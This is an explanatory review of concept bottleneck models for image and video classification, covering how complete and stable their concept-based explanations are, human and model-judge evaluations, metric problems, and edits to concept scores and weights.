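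VLG-CBM's result follows almost automatically from its training. It already had an average of five non-zero weights per class, so the cut affected only the classes with more than five. The other models had learned to combine many more concepts, and Srivastava and colleagues didn't retrain them after the cut. An LF-CBM trained with five concepts per class would presumably pass the test too, though with lower accuracy. The comparison therefore shows how much a short list can omit when a model was trained without that limit, but not that VLG-CBM has better concepts.

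Two of their examples show how much the omitted concepts can contribute. For a photo of a colourful bird, LaBo's top five concepts contributed 0.02 each, while the rest together contributed 41.25. For the same photo, LM4CV's four largest contributions were between 89 and 101, but the concepts outside its top five added up to −171.50. A reader who saw only LM4CV's top five would see strong evidence for the species and none of the evidence against it.

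A complete list of the concepts behind a prediction can still explain it poorly. When Srivastava and colleagues limited LaBo to five concepts per class, the concepts it used to identify a yellow bird included "yellow head is thought to be a sign of maturity and wisdom". The largest contribution to the prediction came from a low score for "sometimes called the 'sea sparrow' due to its black and white plumage".

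Low scores also count as evidence in LF-CBM and VLG-CBM. Both methods rescale each concept's scores to an average of zero, and their explanations mark a concept with a negative score as "NOT". On CUB, such concepts made up 23.1% of the top five concepts in LF-CBM's explanations and 0.56% in VLG-CBM's. They can help a reader, as when the absence of "a rosy breast" supports the prediction of a red-headed woodpecker, but "NOT a brown and white color scheme" explains little because it fits so many birds.

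*Concepts in Motion* tests whether the top concepts matter by removing them from a video classifier. On Breakfast, a dataset of ten cooking activities, setting the four most influential concepts to zero left 2.8% of predictions unchanged, compared with 90.9% when four random concepts were removed. On HMDB51, which has 51 human actions, the figures were 14.2% and 92.6%. The top concepts therefore drive these predictions. However, the top concept closely resembled a class name in 76.9% of HMDB51 explanations with one image network and 90.3% with another, so an explanation can identify the concept that decided the outcome without giving a reason for it.

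### Equally accurate models with different reasons

LF-CBM was about as accurate on ImageNet with a second set of GPT-3 concepts as with the first, but its explanations for the same predictions differed. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with two photos and don't measure how much the explanations overlap in general.

The five GPT-5 concept sets in *Concepts in Motion* varied in length and content, although they came from the same prompt. The prompt for the Breakfast dataset specified more than 100 concepts and included the dataset's name but none of its classes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record a random seed for their original GPT-3.5 concept sets, so nobody can reproduce those lists exactly.

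Two explanations can both be correct because they describe different classifiers. One classifier may recognise a white pelican by its bill and another by its black wingtips. A reader would be wrong to treat either explanation as the reason the photo shows a pelican, or as a description of what the underlying image network has learned. Both versions of LF-CBM for ImageNet use the same ResNet-50, so the differences between their explanations can't come from that network.

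Overlapping concepts can make explanations unstable even when the concept list stays the same. Suppose "hooked bill" and "curved beak" get the same score s on every photo. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all add 2s to the class total. The three models make identical predictions, but their explanations may rank different concepts first. A penalty that favours few non-zero weights would keep only one of the two concepts, and the choice between them would be largely arbitrary.

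Someone who needs a dependable reason for a prediction could generate several concept sets, train a model on each and look for reasons that recur. Agreement between the models still wouldn't show that their scores measure the named concepts, because the models could all share the same mistakes from CLIP.

### What people think of the explanations

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two studies on Mechanical Turk with workers in the United States who had a record of approved work. In one, the workers judged whether LF-CBM's concept scores match the concepts' names. For each of the 4,505 concepts in the ImageNet model, three people saw the ten photos with the highest scores and rated how accurately the concept described them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For comparison, people also rated the names that an automatic method had given to 2,048 features of the original ResNet-50.

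| Rated by | LF-CBM's concepts | ResNet-50's features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, all items | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Mechanical Turk workers, the items that the researchers rated | 3.93 | 3.68 |
| Four of the researchers, without knowing the model | 3.66 | 3.30 |

The workers agreed or strongly agreed with 76.4% of LF-CBM's descriptions and 65.2% of the ResNet-50's. The difference is statistically clear but small, considering that the ResNet-50 is the opaque network that LF-CBM is meant to make interpretable. The ratings are also based on only the ten best photos out of 50,000, so they are weak evidence about the ordinary photos on which the model uses the same concept. LaBo's concepts did far worse in Yang and colleagues' groundability test, but that test required people to select each matching photo separately, which is stricter than rating ten photos together.

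In the other study, by Oikarinen and colleagues, people compared two explanations of the same correct prediction and chose the more reasonable one. Each explanation showed five concept names without their contributions, and left out concepts with negative scores or weights. The study made three comparisons, each using 350 photos with three ratings per photo, for 3,150 ratings in total. People chose LF-CBM's explanation over the ordinary ResNet-50's in 64.2% of ratings, and over that of a ResNet-50 with a sparse final layer in 65.2%. These shares rose to 74.4% and 78.8% after the researchers excluded everyone who had given an inconsistent answer.

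The third comparison was between LF-CBM, which keeps its weights sparse, and a dense version without that limit. Participants had no clear preference. Oikarinen and colleagues had expected the sparse model to win, and they suggest that it didn't because the two models often have similar top five concepts. These concepts often account for 60–70% of the sparse model's decision but only a few percent of the dense model's. Participants couldn't see this difference, so their ratings can't measure how complete an explanation is.

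Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar study for VLG-CBM, with 200 photos and three ratings per photo for each rival method. The scale ran from 1 (the rival's explanation is much more reasonable) to 5 (VLG-CBM's is much more reasonable), with 3 meaning that the two are equal. VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against LF-CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV, about a third of a step above equal. The spread was large, at 1.54 (presumably the standard deviation). It would have been 1.41 if people had used all five answers equally often, so there must have been many ratings at both extremes.

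Shi and colleagues compared their model with SpLiCE, a method that describes CLIP's image vectors in words, on 100 ImageNet photos. Participants found the model's explanation more relevant to the image than SpLiCE's in 64.5% of cases when the model had trained on ImageNet, and in 55.3% when it hadn't.

None of these studies tested whether the explanations help people predict what the model will do or notice when it is wrong. People may also rate the explanations of correct predictions highly when the concept scores are meaningless. VLG-CBM's concept layer can learn to recognise a species instead of the individual concepts that the language model listed for it. When the model then identifies a bird correctly, its top concepts tend to come from that species' list, so they usually suit the photo even if the layer doesn't detect them. A harder test would use photos that the model misclassifies,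 or photos of unusual birds that lack a typical feature.

### Replacing the raters with models

Human studies are expensive to repeat for every new method, so Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) tried to automate them in *CBX-Bench*. They first collected human judgements of explanations from three methods: LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and the model of Tapli and colleagues. They used 100 photos from each of CUB, ImageNet100 and Places365. For each photo, three people compared every pair of explanations, which gave 900 comparisons and 2,700 judgements. The participants, mostly students, could prefer either explanation or call the two equally good or equally bad.

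All three people gave the same answer in 31.4% of comparisons, counting both kinds of tie as one answer. Random choices among the three outcomes would have matched 11% of the time. Two of the three agreed in another 56.4% of comparisons, and all three differed in 12.1%. People share only a weak sense of what makes a good explanation, which limits how well any automatic judge can do.

Their judge is a council of five open-weight models that can process both images and text. Each one sees the photo, the true class, the predicted class and up to five concepts, and scores the explanation from 1 to 9. The overall score is

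q = (sum of the five scores − 5) / 40,

which runs from 0 to 1. Scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 6 add up to 32 and give q = 0.675.

When people preferred one explanation, the council ranked the pair the same way 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On photos where the human preferences were unanimous, it did so 83.3% of the time. The best single model reached 63.3%. Karadag and colleagues chose this council and scale because the combination matched the human answers best. They report the match on those same answers, so it may be somewhat lower on new ones. They decided against showing the models two explanations at once because swapping the order changed between 17% and 33% of the models' answers.

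| Method | Explanation score, CUB | Accuracy, CUB | Explanation score, ImageNet100 | Explanation score, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption bottleneck | 0.709 | 76.9% | 0.737 | – |
| VLG-CBM | 0.590 | 75.8% | 0.553 | 0.582 |
| Tapli and colleagues | 0.491 | 86.7% | 0.550 | 0.605 |
| LF-CBM | 0.486 | 74.3% | 0.500 | 0.596 |
| V2C-CBM | 0.309 | 83.0% | 0.371 | – |

The explanation scores rank the methods very differently from accuracy. On CUB, the two most accurate methods come third and last for explanations. The caption method scores highest by a wide margin on both datasets where the council scored it, but neither it nor V2C-CBM was in the human study. The caption method's concepts come from captions by a Qwen model, and two of the five judges are also Qwen models, so they may favour its style. Three members of the CBX-Bench team also helped to develop the caption method. On Places365,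 the scores are probably too close for 100 photos to separate the methods.

One of the council's criteria, "Concept Faithfulness", is whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance". The judges can't check how the classifier computed its scores, so they can assess only whether the explanation is plausible. The display also rescales the top five contributions to add up to one, so LaBo's five contributions of 0.02 would each appear as 0.2, and the remaining 41.25 wouldn't appear. Karadag and colleagues caution that a high rank doesn't prove an explanation faithful.

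*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* defines concept compliance accuracy as the share of test photos that the model classifies correctly using a set of concepts that meets three criteria. The concepts must fit the photo better than other classes' concepts do, cover the range of concepts written for the true class, and differ from one another. The criteria are based on similarities between image and text vectors, and the measure uses no human judgements.

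With ten concepts per class on CUB, the paper's own method scored 0.75, LaBo 0.69 and VLG-CBM 0.67. LaBo's score is hard to reconcile with its accuracy on CUB, which the paper gives as 63.4%. A photo counts only if the model classifies it correctly, so the score can't exceed accuracy. The two figures may come from different settings.

Another problem is the formula for the first test, which divides the summed similarity of the chosen concepts by the summed similarity of all concepts written for the other classes. The paper requires this ratio to be at least 0.3. Similarities vary little between concepts, so the ratio is close to the number of chosen concepts divided by the number written for the other classes. With ten chosen concepts and at least one for each of the 199 other species, the ratio would be at most about 0.05, and no photo could pass. The measure may have been calculated differently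 from the printed formula, but until that is clear, readers have little reason to trust the ranking.

### Editing a score or a weight

A person can also use an explanation to correct the model. Oikarinen and colleagues sort LF-CBM's errors into four kinds: the photo's label is wrong or ambiguous, the concept set lacks a necessary concept, a concept score is wrong, or a weight is wrong. Someone can fix a wrong score or weight without retraining the model.

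Editing a concept's score can change a single prediction. LF-CBM classified a photo of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, because "a hat" had a score of 2.70. Setting that score to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer". The scores are rescaled, so 0 stands for an average score and doesn't mean the concept is absent.

Editing a weight changes the rule for every photo. In one case, the model classified a hamper as a shopping basket, although its five highest-scoring concepts, which included "a laundry basket" and "made of rope or string", all looked right. After some research, Oikarinen and colleagues concluded that hampers are more often woven, and chose "made of rope or string" for the edit. They raised its weight for the hamper and lowered its weight for the shopping basket by the same amount,

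Δw = (Δa + b) / (2s),

where Δa is the shopping basket's lead in the class totals, s is the concept's score and b is the lead that the hamper should have afterwards. With invented values of Δa = 1, s = 2.5 and b = 0.5, Δw is 0.3. The hamper's total then rises by 0.75 and the shopping basket's falls by 0.75, which turns a deficit of 1 into a lead of 0.5.

Five such edits changed ten of the model's 4.5 million weights. Accuracy on the 50,000 validation photos rose from 71.98% to 72.02%, as 38 predictions became correct and 17 became wrong. Across the ten classes involved, the gain was 4.2 percentage points. The edits were chosen to improve accuracy on these same photos, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

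The formula works for any concept with a positive score, whatever its name. A meaningful name should help a person find an edit that also corrects other photos of hampers. Testing this would require comparing edits chosen by name with edits to randomly chosen high-scoring concepts, and Oikarinen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Whether corrections help when a language model wrote the concepts

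Koh and colleagues could test interventions on CUB by replacing predicted concept scores with human labels. Concepts from a language model have no such labels, so the correct score is harder to determine.

*Concepts in Motion* tested manual edits on 30 misclassified videos from each of two datasets, choosing videos whose true class was among the model's top five predictions. Changing one concept throughout the video corrected 20% of the errors on Breakfast and 47% on HMDB51. Changing up to four corrected 80% and 83%, respectively. For example, a video of a person applying lipstick was misclassified as shaving, and setting "barber chair" to zero corrected the error. Changing a few concepts can therefore redirect a prediction, but the test didn't measure whether a person who is unsure of the right answer would find the same edits, or how often such a person would make a correct prediction wrong.

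Shi and colleagues tested corrections on the full test sets of ImageNet and CUB, using concepts from GPT-3.5. For each photo, they took every concept labelled as present and raised its score by the same moderate amount. As a control, they shuffled the labels so that each photo had the same number of scores raised, but for the wrong concepts.

| | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the correction | 81.74% | 76.46% |
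| Accuracy after the correction | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Accuracy with shuffled labels | 81.08% | 53.54% |
| Errors corrected | 41.08% | 60.67% |
| Correct predictions spoiled | 2.67% | 9.92% |

This is the largest test of interventions with language-model concepts described here, and the gains are substantial. But the labels may reveal each photo's true class. For the training photos, Shi and colleagues prompted their object detector only with the concepts listed for the photo's true class. If they labelled the test photos the same way, every raised score belonged to a concept from the correct class's list, and accuracy would rise even if the detector had marked those concepts at random. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the class as well as their link to what the photo shows.

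A stricter control would raise the scores of random concepts from the true class's list. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from knowing the class. Researchers could also have people mark the visible concepts without telling them the species, which is closer to how someone would correct a model when they don't already know the answer.
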